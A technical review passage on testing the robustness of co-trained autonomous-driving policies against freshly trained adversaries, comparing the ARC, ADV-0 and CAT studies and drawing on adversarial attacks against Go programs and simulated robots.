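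Supporting a claim about a training method requires several co-trained policies as well as several attackers. Czempin and Gleave trained five policies per method in most experiments and attacked each with three attackers. Some of their self-play policies were robust and others were weak. The 15 attacks involved only five policies, so they are not 15 independent tests of self-play. If a company is evaluating a single policy it intends to release, variation between policy training runs doesn't matter.

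### Results in ordinary driving

A score based only on harm favors overly cautious policies, such as the *ARC* policy that never crashed. Training against attackers can also make a policy worse at its normal task. Czempin and Gleave note that after Gleave and colleagues retrained a humanoid runner against one blocker, it did worse against its original, non-adversarial opponent.

Testers should also run the frozen policy in ordinary driving, with the same settings as in the attack, and report its progress and crashes. Progress can mean trips completed, average speed or average gap to the car ahead. Testers who require a minimum standard of useful driving should set it before the attack.

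A large improvement under attack may not justify even a small loss of safety in ordinary driving. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that retraining lowers the crash probability under attack from 38 to 12 per cent but raises ordinary crashes from 0.1 to 0.3 per 1,000 trips. Retraining then prevents 0.26 crashes per attacked trip and adds 0.0002 per ordinary trip, so it reduces total crashes only if hostile drivers attack more than about one trip in 1,300. Below that rate, a developer might still choose the retrained policy if crashes under attack were more severe than ordinary ones.

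### Reusing attackers

Once developers use a fresh adversary to improve the policy, it becomes a training adversary. If they retrain the policy against the attacker that caused crashes in 38 per cent of episodes, that attacker's crash rate might fall to 2 per cent while a newly trained attacker achieves 35 per cent. Retraining would then have lowered the measured worst case by 3 percentage points, not 36.

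This has happened in Go. In February 2024 the developer of KataGo, a leading open-source program, added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' attackers to the program's training data. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at one of the search settings they tested.

Developers can also bias an attacker's results without training on it. If they measure 20 versions of a policy against the same five attackers and release the one with the lowest score, they have selected it partly for its resistance to those attackers. Its score is therefore biased downward, just as the highest of several attack results is biased upward. The same applies if they use the scores to adjust the reward or decide when to stop training.

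Old attackers are still useful for checking that a known flaw hasn't returned. For the score, testers should train new attackers against each version the developers intend to release, and withhold the results from the developers until the policy is final. An attacker that has influenced one policy can still test an unrelated one, but only as a stored adversary.

### What to report

A test report should state:

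- the exact version and settings of the frozen policy, the permitted attacker set and the harm measure
- how the testers trained the attackers, including their number, starting weights, access to the policy and training budget
- the harm caused by every finished attacker, not only the strongest
- the strongest attacker's result in new episodes, with its interval and the number of episodes and separate locations
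- the effort needed to reach a stated level of harm, with unsuccessful runs included
- the hardest planted flaw that the same attack found
- the estimate of the game value and its source, or a statement that the score is raw harm
- the same policy's progress and crashes in ordinary driving
- any use of the attackers or test scenes to train, adjust or select the policy

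## What fresh adversaries have shown about driving policies

Kuutti and colleagues ran the most direct test in *ARC* (Adversarially Robust Control). They co-trained several car-following policies, froze them and trained five new adversaries against each one. *ADV-0* reports many more results, on more realistic roads, but its tests mostly use attacks selected from a generator's proposed paths, and they don't train an attacker to beat the finished policy.

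### How ARC trained its policies

All the ARC policies started as copies of the imitation network from the 2020 experiments. That network has three hidden layers of 50 units and learned by copying the pedal commands of the default driver in IPG CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator. Kuutti and colleagues first trained five adversarial lead cars against it for 2,500 episodes. They then trained the follower and its adversaries together for another 2,500 episodes, each lasting five minutes or until a crash. To save time, they ran this training in a neural network that imitates the simulator and can be up to 20 times faster.

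In most co-training schemes each side has its own reward, but in ARC only the adversary has one. A second network, the critic, estimates how well the adversary should do from each situation. The difference between what happened and that estimate is the advantage of the action. The adversary adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

L = −ln(probability of the action) × advantage − β × entropy

where the entropy term encourages varied behaviour and has a tiny weight (β = 0.0001). Suppose the lead car brakes, the gap closes more than the critic expected, and the advantage is 2. If the adversary had given that braking a probability of 0.2, the first term is 3.2. Raising the probability to 0.4 lowers the term to 1.8, so the adversary becomes more likely to brake like this again.

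The follower adjusts its own weights to increase the same loss. This works because the adversary observes the follower's pedal command, so a small change in the command changes the adversary's output and therefore the loss. The learning algorithm can trace that effect back through both networks. Kuutti and colleagues point out that this avoids having to design a reward for the follower, and that the method works with any pretrained policy whose weights are accessible.

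However, the shared loss rewards the follower whenever its current adversary becomes less likely to repeat a successful move, rather than counting crashes. The follower can therefore gain without driving more safely, and even perfect training on this loss would not guarantee the lowest possible worst-case harm.

Kuutti and colleagues worried that the follower would forget how to drive in normal traffic, so they added a penalty for departing from the original network. The follower minimises

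−L + λ |a − a₀|

where a is its pedal command, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration, and a₀ is the command that the original network would have given in the same situation. With λ = 50,000, a difference of only 0.1 adds 5,000 to the loss. The penalty applies in every situation, including those where the original command leads to a crash, so it also holds back some of the corrections that the follower needs.

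The main experiment varied the number of adversaries, n. The follower drove in n parallel simulations, each with a different adversary. It learned from all the simulations, while each adversary learned only from its own. The total stayed at 2,500 episodes, so a single adversary got all of them, each of 25 adversaries got about 100, and each of 50 got about 50. Two further policies, one with the penalty and one without it, trained against a single adversary that had stopped learning.

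### Crashes caused by the new adversaries

After each policy was trained, five new lead cars were each trained for 2,500 episodes to attack it. A separate test measured ordinary driving behind lead cars that kept their speeds between 17 and 40 m/s.

| Policy | Mean crashes per attack run | Average episode of first crash | Crash rate after first crash | Average time gap in ordinary driving | Crashes in ordinary driving |
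|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 245 | 35% | 1.99 s | 0 |
| Fixed adversary, no penalty | 0 | none | none | 21.08 s | 0 |
| Fixed adversary, with penalty | 2,490 | 3 | 99.7% | 3.30 s | 55 |
| n = 1 | 1,150 | 16 | 46% | 2.02 s | 0 |
| n = 5 | 456 | 538 | 23% | 1.99 s | 0 |
| n = 10 | 224 | 532 | 11% | 1.99 s | 0 |
| n = 25 | 78 | 1,146 | 6% | 1.99 s | 0 |
| n = 50 | 320 | 775 | 19% | 1.99 s | 0 |

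The crash counts are means per attacker. *ARC* describes the results for the five values of n as averages over five runs, and the original network's 800 matches the mean of 799.6 from the 2020 experiments. The fixed-adversary figures are presumably means as well. The crash rate after the first crash is the mean count divided by the episodes that remained, and it is approximate because both numbers are averages over several attackers.

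Co-training against a single learning adversary made the policy easier to exploit. The mean number of crashes rose from 800 to 1,150, and the first crash came at episode 16 instead of episode 245. An adversary has learned very little after 16 episodes, so almost random speed changes were enough to cause a crash.

The ordinary-driving test did not reveal this problem. The n = 1 policy had no crashes there, and its smallest gap to the car ahead was 32 metres, compared with 24 metres for the original. Its speed differed from the lead car's by at most 3.2 m/s, compared with 8.9 m/s for the original. By these measures, it looks safer than the original. The test may have missed the problem partly because its lead cars never went below 17 m/s, while the adversaries could slow to 12 m/s. If so, a simple test with lead-car speeds varying randomly between 12 and 30 m/s would probably have found it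 without a trained attacker.

The policy that trained against a fixed adversary with the penalty did far worse, crashing in nearly every attacked episode. Kuutti and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training adversary. But it also crashed 55 times in ordinary driving, where the original never crashed, and its speed there differed from the lead car's by as much as 35.5 m/s. A policy that had forgotten how to follow a car would produce the same results. Telling the two explanations apart would require its crash count against the adversary it trained with, which *ARC* doesn't report.

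Without the penalty, the policy trained against a fixed adversary had no crashes, because it kept an average gap of 21 seconds. From 585 metres back, even a follower travelling at 30 m/s would need more than half a minute to reach a lead car travelling at 12 m/s. An adversary that can only speed up and slow down therefore has little chance of making such a driver crash.

### What the number of adversaries changed

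Policies that trained against several adversaries were harder to exploit. Crashes fell to 456 with five adversaries, 224 with ten and 78 with 25, and all of these policies drove almost exactly like the original in ordinary traffic. They did not keep a longer gap, so the excessive caution of the no-penalty policy cannot explain the improvement.

When the driving policy was co-trained with 25 adversaries, fresh attackers still found failures that the training adversaries had missed, causing an average of 78 crashes each. By the end of co-training, the training adversaries were almost harmless, earning a reward of about 0.5 per step. The reward is one divided by the time gap, so 0.5 corresponds to the two-second gap of ordinary driving. *ARC* gives no crash count for the training adversaries, so the overfitting gap cannot be calculated exactly, but it was clearly above zero. If every crash was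 avoidable, as Kuutti and colleagues intended, all the crashes caused by the fresh attackers are residual exploitability.

The result got worse again with 50 adversaries. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that each simulation then had too few episodes for the follower to learn how to counter its adversary, and they expect that a larger total number of episodes would allow more adversaries. They did not test this. The reversal could also be due to chance, since the paper appears to report only one co-trained policy for each number of adversaries. With a different random seed, another policy trained with 50 adversaries might have had 100 crashes, or 600.

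The same doubt applies to the headline result, a 90.25 per cent reduction in crashes (from 800 to 78). This figure comes from the best of five settings, which was chosen using the same tests that produced the figure, so some of the improvement may be luck. A new co-training run with 25 adversaries, followed by a new attack, would show how much.

*ARC* also does not show how much the penalty contributed. Only one policy trained without it, and that policy's adversary was fixed. A run with 25 learning adversaries and no penalty would show whether varied opponents alone prevent excessive caution or the follower also needs the penalty.

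### How far the ARC crash counts can be trusted

The crashes were counted while the attackers were still training. For the n = 25 policy, crashes occurred in 3 per cent of all episodes but in about 6 per cent of those after the first crash, and a fully trained attacker might cause them more often still. Adjusting for the delay before the first crash doesn't change the ranking of the policies.

The averages also don't show how many crashes the strongest attacker caused, which is what matters for worst-case harm. A mean of 78 over five runs is 390 crashes in total, so the most successful attacker caused between 78 and 390 of them, or 3 to 16 per cent of its episodes. For the n = 50 policy, the range is 320 to 1,600 crashes, or 13 to 64 per cent. These ranges overlap slightly, so the means alone don't prove that the n = 25 policy has fewer crashes in the worst case.

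The attacks were limited to one lane and a single lead car that could only accelerate and brake, at speeds between 12 and 30 m/s. None of the policies faced a cut-in, in training or in the attack. It is unclear whether the fresh attackers learned in CarMaker or in the faster imitation of it. If they used the imitation, some crashes might come from its errors, and the attackers might have missed crashes that are possible in CarMaker.

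Finally, the fresh attackers closely resembled the training adversaries. Both learned with advantage actor-critic and earned the same reward for small gaps. Both had a short-term memory, so they could carry out feints lasting several seconds, but their reward did not favor a crash over prolonged tailgating. An attacker trained with a different reward or algorithm might have found crashes in the n = 25 policy much earlier than episode 1,146.

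Attack results are lower bounds, so these limits cast doubt on the low count for n = 25 but not on the high count for n = 1.

### ADV-0 and CAT in five kinds of traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* trains its ADV-0 policies on 400 scenes and tests them on 100 others. The nine-second scenes come from real traffic recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and include multiple lanes and junctions. In each attacked scene, an adversary moves one vehicle off its recorded path to try to make the driving policy fail.

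The main rival is an older method. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, also trained policies in scenes that adapt to their current weaknesses, but their attacker has no weights that change during training. For each scene, a network that has already learned from ordinary traffic proposes possible paths for one opposing vehicle. The method compares every path with the policy's most recent drives in that scene and gives it the score

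(probability of the path in ordinary traffic) × Σ (probability of the drive × αᵏ)

The sum covers only the drives in which the two vehicles would overlap. Here k is the time step of the first overlap, and α is a number up to 1 that gives later collisions less weight, because predictions become less reliable over time.

In an invented example, α is 0.99 and there are five equally likely drives. One path has a probability of 0.2 and would hit the car in one of the five drives after 20 steps, so its score is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.82, or about 0.03. Another has a probability of 0.1 and would hit the car in all five drives after 40 steps, so its score is 0.1 × 1 × 0.67, or about 0.07. CAT therefore chooses the second path, and the opposing vehicle follows it whatever the driving policy does. The policy trains in the resulting scene, and its new drive joins the record for the next round.

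Zhang and colleagues prove that a path chosen in this way minimises the policy's return if the policy always heads for its destination and any collision ends the episode. They call the attacks closed-loop because the choice of path depends on how the policy has been driving, but the attacker cannot react within an episode.

The cross-tests run policies from five training methods in five kinds of traffic. The traffic comes from ADV-0, CAT, replayed recordings, a "heuristic" attack that changes the opposing vehicle's path so that it cuts in or brakes in front of the tested car, and SAGE, the generator from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a crash, averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms with five training runs each.

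| Training method | Replay | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, full method | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| ADV-0, generator not trained | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| Heuristic | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Replay only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 |

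On average, ADV-0-trained policies crashed in 24.0 per cent of episodes and CAT-trained policies in 27.9 per cent. About half the difference remains when ADV-0's generator doesn't learn and only ranks its proposals by the policy's estimated return.

The advantage is consistent across algorithms, ranging from 2.6 percentage points for TD3 to 5.5 for SAC. The ADV-0-trained policies crashed more often than the CAT-trained ones in only one of the 30 combinations of algorithm and traffic, TD3 in replayed traffic. All 30 comparisons used the same 100 scenes, so they are not independent confirmations. The ADV-0-trained policies also completed more of their routes, an average of 71.0 per cent against 67.6 per cent for the CAT-trained ones, so caution doesn't explain their advantage.

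All of these policies still drive poorly. The best group crashed in 15.9 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic and no attack, compared with 28.9 per cent under the ADV-0 attack, so more than half of the crashes under attack could have happened without it. Some of the crashes in replayed traffic may have happened because the replayed vehicles cannot react to the car.

### Whether the cross-tests show overfitting

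*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* says that policies from rival methods often do well against the attacks they were trained against but worse against unfamiliar ones. The average crash rates give little support to this claim. CAT-trained policies crashed in 31.3 per cent of episodes under the CAT attack, but less often under two of the three unfamiliar attacks, SAGE and the heuristic.

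The policies trained only on replayed traffic again serve as a baseline for how hard each attack is, which makes the comparison fairer. Compared with them, CAT training lowered the crash rate by 5.5 points under the CAT attack and by 3.2 to 4.9 points under the three others. The policies trained with the full ADV-0 method and those trained on the heuristic attack also improved most under the CAT attack, by 9.7 and 5.7 points. CAT's attacks therefore seem to be the easiest to train against with any of these methods, which could explain why CAT training helped slightly more against its own attack.

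Training on the heuristic attack lowered the crash rate by 3.1 points under that attack and by more under ADV-0 and CAT.

Another experiment in the same paper compares policies before and after training, which largely cancels out the strength of the attack. The researchers took two motion planners, PlanTF and SMART, which had learned from recordings and choose a new path once a second. They fine-tuned both with ADV-0 and tested them in the same five kinds of traffic.

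| Traffic | PlanTF before | PlanTF after | SMART before | SMART after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 22.0% | 19.9% | 25.5% | 23.0% |
| ADV-0 | 42.0% | 29.3% | 46.0% | 34.0% |
| CAT | 38.5% | 27.3% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| SAGE | 40.7% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 35.2% |
| Heuristic | 35.2% | 24.6% | 38.4% | 29.2% |

PlanTF improved by 12.7 points under ADV-0, the attack it had trained on, and by 10.2 to 11.2 points under the other attacks. SMART improved by 12.0 points under both ADV-0 and CAT, and by a little over 9 under the remaining two. Most of the improvement carried over to attacks not used in training. A small part may be specific to ADV-0, although differences of two or three points are within the variation between training runs.

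The other attacks are not very different, though. ADV-0, CAT and SAGE all build on DenseTNT, a motion predictor trained on ordinary traffic, and differ mainly in how they adapt it or select from its paths. A policy that has learned to handle the dangerous paths from one of them has probably met many of those from the others. Only the heuristic attack constructs its paths in another way, and the cross-tests seem to have used a mild version of it. The heuristic attack made PPO policies trained on replayed traffic crash in 69.6 per cent of episodes in the paper's separate comparison of attacks, but in 38.1 per cent in the cross-tests. Crash rates under the ADV-0 and CAT attacks did not drop similarly between the two experiments.

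One result does resemble the failures in *ARC*. For policies trained with TD3, the researchers tried a generator that learned once from the untrained policy's weaknesses and then stayed fixed. The resulting policies crashed in 37.8 per cent of episodes on average, compared with 34.4 per cent for policies trained without attacks and 25.5 per cent when the generator kept learning alongside the policy. In *ARC* too, training against a fixed attacker could leave a policy worse off than no adversarial training, though the damage there was much greater. Here, the policies trained against the fixed generator also completed more of their routes than those trained without attacks (71.8 per cent compared with 67.2).

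### Whether any ADV-0 attacker learned from the final policy

The appendices describe the test procedure in detail and include no step in which a generator trains against the finished, frozen policy. In the procedure for comparing attacks, the policy first drives through the scene in replayed traffic. The generator then proposes 32 paths for the opposing vehicle, estimates the harm from each and selects the worst. The opposing vehicle follows that path without reacting. The attack therefore depends on how the policy drove once when nobody was attacking it, and the generator does not change if the attack fails.

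The main cross-tests probably used the untrained generator rather than the one that the ADV-0 policies had trained against. The policies' average reward in the traffic labelled "ADV-0" was 44.60, exactly the same as their reward against the untrained generator in a separate comparison. Their reward against the trained generator was 43.47, so the main table probably leaves out the stronger attacker. The separate comparison gives rewards and safety costs but no crash rates, so there is no figure for how often these policies crashed against the trained generator.

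The overfitting gap remains unknown because the cross-tests don't include a fresh adversary or, it seems, the training adversary. They show how well the policies cope with several ready-made attacks, but a small difference in performance between those attacks doesn't mean that the gap is small.

A stronger attack on these policies is certainly possible. To check ADV-0's quick estimates of harm, the researchers took 20 test scenes at four points in co-training, including the end, generated 32 paths for each scene and simulated every path against the current policy. The results also show how much the harm depends on the choice of path.

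| How the path was chosen | Crashes | Failures without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31% | 7% |
| By estimated risk of collision | 57% | 8% |
| By estimated return, as in ADV-0 | 51% | 21% |
| By lowest return in full simulation | 54% | 23% |

These percentages include policies from the middle of training, so they are not comparable with the 24.0 per cent average in the cross-tests. Still, choosing paths by collision risk caused more crashes than ADV-0's own rule, and more even than a full simulation that looked for the lowest return, because return also counts delays and leaving the road. For a test that measures crashes, the best attack would be any of the 32 paths that caused one. At least 57 per cent of scenes must have such a path, and the researchers could calculate the share for the finished policies from simulations they have already run.

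They also report that an attacker trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, as in *ARC*, failed to converge in preliminary experiments. An attacker in these scenes has to produce a whole path through noisy traffic, whereas ARC's adversary chooses only an acceleration. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the policies, and mainly shows that this type of attacker needs a better starting point than random weights.

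### How published tests compare

The five levels of test from the section on definitions help show which conclusions each study of trained attackers can support. The table sorts the studies by the attacker that the finished policy faced.

| Study | Attacker in the test | Level |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* | The adversaries from the policy's own training | Same adversary |
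| *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* | One fixed adversary, applied to planners it had not trained against | Stored adversary |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | Several generators that choose new paths for each policy | Generator rerun, with some variety of attack |
| Kuutti and colleagues, *ARC* | Five new lead cars that learn to defeat the frozen policy | Fresh adversary of the same kind |

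Zhang and colleagues report safer driving in both replayed and adversarial traffic on scenes not used in training. CAT's generator doesn't learn, so testers can at most rerun its selection of paths against the finished policy.

The table leaves out the attacks by Behzadan and Munir, Fan and colleagues, and Kuutti and colleagues (2020) because their targets were not co-trained.

*ARC* is the only one of these studies that trained fresh adversaries against frozen co-trained policies, and it used the simplest setting, with one follower in one lane. The evidence that co-training against many opponents helps therefore comes only from that setting. The evidence from complex roads is much broader, but the attackers there didn't learn from the policies they attacked. None of the studies trained a fresh adversary of a different kind against a co-trained policy, such as one that cuts in when the training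 adversary could only brake.

The phrase "unseen adversary" can describe an attacker that was trained against the finished policy or one that was not. A CAT attack is unseen by an ADV-0-trained policy because the policy never trained on it. ARC's new lead cars were also unseen, but they had been trained against the policy for 2,500 episodes. Anyone judging a robustness claim should check whether the attacker was trained after the policy's weights were frozen.

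The missing test for ADV-0 would take little compute. A full training run takes 5.9 hours on two NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards, compared with 4.5 hours when the generator doesn't learn, so the generator's learning adds about 1.4 hours. Testers could freeze an ADV-0-trained policy and a CAT-trained one, restart the generator from ordinary traffic for each, and give it the same amount of training against each policy. They could then simulate all 32 proposed paths in each test scene and count the scenes in which at least one path causes a crash. If the ADV-0-trained policy still crashed less often, its lead in the cross-tests would be much more convincing. If the two crash rates converged, the lead would probably reflect familiarity with a certain type of path.

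## Why policies overfit to their training adversary

The driving experiments show that co-trained policies can fail against fresh adversaries, but they give little evidence about why. Researchers have attacked simulated robots and game-playing programs more thoroughly, and their results suggest four causes, each of which calls for a different remedy. The policy may have learned a habit that works only against its training adversary, or it may never have been trained against the type of attack that beats it. It may also have forgotten something it learned earlier, or its training adversary may have been too weak for it to learn much.

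### A defence against one side only

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate how habits form with a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind, which can blow from the north or the south. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It then copes well with this adversary but is vulnerable to wind from the south and may become unstable when there is no wind.

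Making the adversary's actions random helps less than one might expect. Its network typically outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the simulator draws a new force from that distribution at every step. If the standard deviation is small, the wind still comes from one side, and if it is large, the gusts mostly cancel out. For example, 100 independent gusts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 newtons produce an average force of only about 1 newton. The robot therefore never has to prepare for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side. An adversary that chose a side at random before each episode and kept to it would force the robot to prepare for both, but the standard network can't do this.

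A driving policy whose adversary always cuts in from the left could learn to keep to the right edge of its lane, which brings it closer to a car cutting in from the right. But a driving adversary is less limited than the wind, because its position reflects its earlier choices. Once it has drifted into the left lane, it can observe this and attack from the left, so one network could in principle learn both attacks. An adversary with memory, or a generator that draws a whole path at once, has even more freedom. In practice, a single training run may still converge on one attack, as Kuutti and colleagues found in 2020.

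### How to read a table of swapped adversaries

The swap test of Vinitsky and colleagues can reveal such habits. They tested every robot against the adversaries from every training run, with 20 trials per combination. The adversaries added their own motor commands to the robot's, up to a quarter of its maximum. Only the robots that had trained against three adversaries held up well against adversaries from other runs.

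A driving test can use the same layout. The figures in this invented example are crash rates in per cent, and the last row is for a policy that trained without an adversary.

| Policy | Adversary from run 1 | Adversary from run 2 | Adversary from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Run 2 | 26 | 4 | 35 |
| Run 3 | 24 | 30 | 5 |
| No adversary | 27 | 31 | 34 |

The co-trained policies crash in 4 per cent of episodes on average against their own adversaries and in 29 per cent against the other adversaries. The policy in the last row averages 31 per cent, so co-training taught each policy to handle its own adversary and little else. If the last row had averaged 60 per cent, the gap between 4 and 29 would be the same, but the policies would have learned a good deal that carried over to other adversaries. In the table, a strong adversary appears as a column of high figures and a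 weak policy as a row of them.

Low figures everywhere are harder to interpret because all the adversaries may be weak. Vinitsky and colleagues raised this possibility for their three-adversary runs and addressed it by testing the robots with altered friction and body mass. The table gives the average reward in eight tests with altered friction.

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries |
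|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 |
| Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 |

The hopper's large gain supports their reading that the robots had really become more robust, but the ant gained almost nothing from the extra adversaries. The hopper's gain also varied between tests. In three of the eight hopper tests, hoppers trained against three adversaries earned a reward of about 600, compared with about 550 for those trained without an adversary and about 1,700 for those trained with randomly varied friction and mass.

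In the swap test, each cell for the robots trained against three adversaries is an average over the three adversaries from one run, which can hide a single strong adversary. Driving testers can avoid this by giving each adversary its own column.

The tables should also include adversaries from other training methods and a column for ordinary conditions. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) does both for controllers that steer a wind farm's turbines. One controller did very well in clean conditions and against the first adversary, but in four of the other adversarial cases its power output fell almost to that of a farm with no steering. The adversaries trained by self-play were by far the most harmful across controllers from all the training methods, so a table without them would have made the controllers look more robust.

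### A fixed flaw and an untouched one

Retraining can remove one weakness from a policy and leave another, as it did with the humanoid runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained. The first adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The runner lost 86 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker when it could see the blocker's position, but won 99 per cent when the researchers hid that position. The blocker did not physically interfere with the runner, which therefore fell because of what it observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. The adversary had to find particular positions that disrupted the runner's network.

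Retraining mostly removed this reaction, but the new blocker won by tripping the runner, which the first blocker had won without doing. The new blocker also beat the original runner, which suggests that the runner was already vulnerable to tripping before retraining. But a blocker on the ground might instead have beaten the original runner by confusing it, as the first one did. Testing the new blocker against the original runner while hiding the blocker from the runner's view would distinguish between the two explanations.

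The attack that relies on confusing postures may carry over poorly to driving. In sumo wrestling, Gleave and colleagues found it much less effective between four-legged robots, whose joint positions are described by 15 numbers, than between humanoids, which need 24. The car-following networks observe only three numbers, and a lead car affects two of them, the relative speed and the time gap. A policy that uses camera images receives far more numbers, but other vehicles can change them only by moving, so it is unclear how easily they could confuse it. The tripping attack has a closer parallel in driving. An adversary that can win by braking gains nothing from learning to cut in until the policy can handle braking.

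### What retraining makes a policy forget

Gleave and colleagues retrained one runner against the adversary alone, and it lost its ability to play against a normal opponent. They retrained another against a random mixture of the adversary and the normal opponent. This runner kept more of that ability, but the normal opponent won 57 per cent of games against it, up from 48 per cent before retraining.

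Mixing in normal opponents does not reliably prevent forgetting. *Imitating Opponent to Win* retrained players in four robot games against a mix of an adversary and the normal opponent. It compared adversaries trained with Gleave and colleagues' method to those trained with its own, which also learned to predict the target's next move. The table shows the percentage of games the players won against the normal opponent.

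| Game | Before retraining | After, with Gleave and colleagues' method | After, with the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks | 71 | 62 | 87 |
| Running past a blocker | 62 | 64 | 72 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 93 | 76 | 95 |
| Sumo, four-legged robots | 44 | 24 | 33 |

Retraining against the older kind of adversary made players worse at the normal game in three of four cases, while retraining against the newer kind made them better in three. The effect therefore depends on the adversary as well as the mixture.

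Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the program played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers had not planned to keep the games from all earlier rounds, but the program's store of training games was large enough to hold them, which helped it avoid forgetting how to beat earlier adversaries. At moderate search settings and above, the final program beat every adversary it had trained against.

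The defended program had still lost some general strength. The original program won 66 per cent of games against it when both used 4,096 search steps per move.

A driving policy doesn't get the same protection automatically. PPO and similar algorithms learn from recent episodes and then discard them, so old adversaries disappear from the data unless the developers keep running them. Developers should mix earlier adversaries and ordinary traffic into co-training, then test the policy against both.

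### The fresh adversary in Go

By the end of the nine rounds, the final Go program was winning about 97 per cent of its training games against its latest adversary. A freshly trained adversary won 81 per cent of its games against the program when the program used 512 search steps per move. Training this adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program.

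Tseng and colleagues took two steps to keep the fresh adversary independent. They gave it no access to the program's intermediate versions, so it could not follow the path the training adversaries had taken. They also started it from an early checkpoint, saved when the attacker could first beat the original program at one search step per move but had not yet learned the attack that the nine rounds targeted. It then trained only against the final program, while they repeatedly doubled that program's search from 1 to 512 steps.

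The adversary was only partly independent of the original attack, because it started from an earlier checkpoint of the same training run and used the same learning method. Tseng and colleagues also noticed that the finished adversary still resembled that checkpoint in style.

A second fresh adversary, which started from the finished original attacker, won 91 per cent of games at 512 steps. At 4,096 steps, however, the two fresh adversaries won only 4 and 5 per cent. The strongest attacker at that setting was the last training adversary, which was trained further against the final program. It won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 steps and 42 per cent at 65,536, but it used 26 per cent as much computation as the defender, about five times as much as the first fresh adversary used. Independent attackers are more likely to find something new, but they aren't necessarily strong, and a tester who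 had run only the most independent one would have thought the program fairly safe at 4,096 steps.

### Why most new attacks resembled the old one

All nine training adversaries and both freshly trained ones used a "cyclic" attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lures the program into forming a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. The program doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late, whereas an amateur would capture the small group first.

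The attacks differed in details, such as the size and position of the group inside the ring. One fresh adversary left many of its own stones open to capture, and the other passed on its first few turns. A human would see these as the same trick, and the same defence beats them all. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the program's defences did not generalise smoothly from one variation to the next.

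The attacks may also have stayed similar because each training adversary continued from the previous one, which made a small change to the old trick the easiest thing to find. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first fresh adversary started from an early checkpoint, before the cyclic attack had emerged, and found it anyway. An attacker trained from the same checkpoint against another version of KataGo found a completely different trick, in which the program needlessly gives away two stones. The starting point therefore allowed other attacks, and the cyclic weakness was probably the easiest to find in the defended program.

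Neither the type of network nor a lack of examples explains the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different type of network, a transformer, and it lost 78 per cent of games to a cyclic attacker. When KataGo's developer trained it on positions from earlier attackers, one attacker's win rate at 4,096 steps fell from 65 to 3 per cent, but the next cyclic attacker still won 75 per cent of games. If the older attacker counts as the training adversary, the overfitting gap is 72 percentage points.

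Similarly, a following car that has learned to handle a lead car that slows to 15 m/s, speeds up and brakes might fail when the lead car slows to 20 m/s instead. Testers who find a crash should therefore vary the speeds and timing of the manoeuvre before concluding that retraining has fixed the failure.

The size of the effect may be different in driving. A Go attacker has the whole game to build an unusual position, while a lead car has only a few ways to move. Nearly all of the Go program's losses were avoidable, since even amateurs beat the original attacker, but some crashes are unavoidable for any driver. The dependence on search could apply to driving policies that plan ahead, because they too have limited time to examine possible futures.

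### Training adversaries that teach too little

Finding a new attack usually takes more computation than learning to resist it. In Go, the nine attacks used 18 times as much computation as the nine defences. To save computation, Tseng and colleagues stopped training some of the later adversaries early, and those from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were weak. The researchers doubted whether training against such adversaries taught the program anything useful. Developers of driving policies have the same incentive to stop an adversary's training early.

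*Imitating Opponent to Win* tested retrained players against the strongest adversary from its own method. In the penalty and running games, players retrained against adversaries from older methods won less than 60 per cent of the time, while players retrained with either version of the paper's method did much better. The older adversaries may have been too weak, but familiarity could also explain the difference, since one of the two better groups had trained against the test adversary itself and the other against a closely related one.

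An adversary's win rate is also a poor guide to how much a policy improves by training against it. In the running game, *Imitating Opponent to Win* compared an older method, whose adversary won 68 per cent of games, with a simpler version of its own method, whose adversary won 58 per cent. The runner retrained against the weaker adversary beat the normal opponent in 71 per cent of games, compared with 63 per cent for the runner retrained against the stronger one.

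A policy learns little from an adversary that wins in ways no policy could resist. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studies this problem in games where the players' interests partly coincide. An adversary rewarded for its partner's failure can ruin the game for both, and several standard training methods failed for this reason. An attack designed to avoid such sabotage still found a serious weakness in a frozen policy, cutting its reward from 240 when playing with itself to 4.6.

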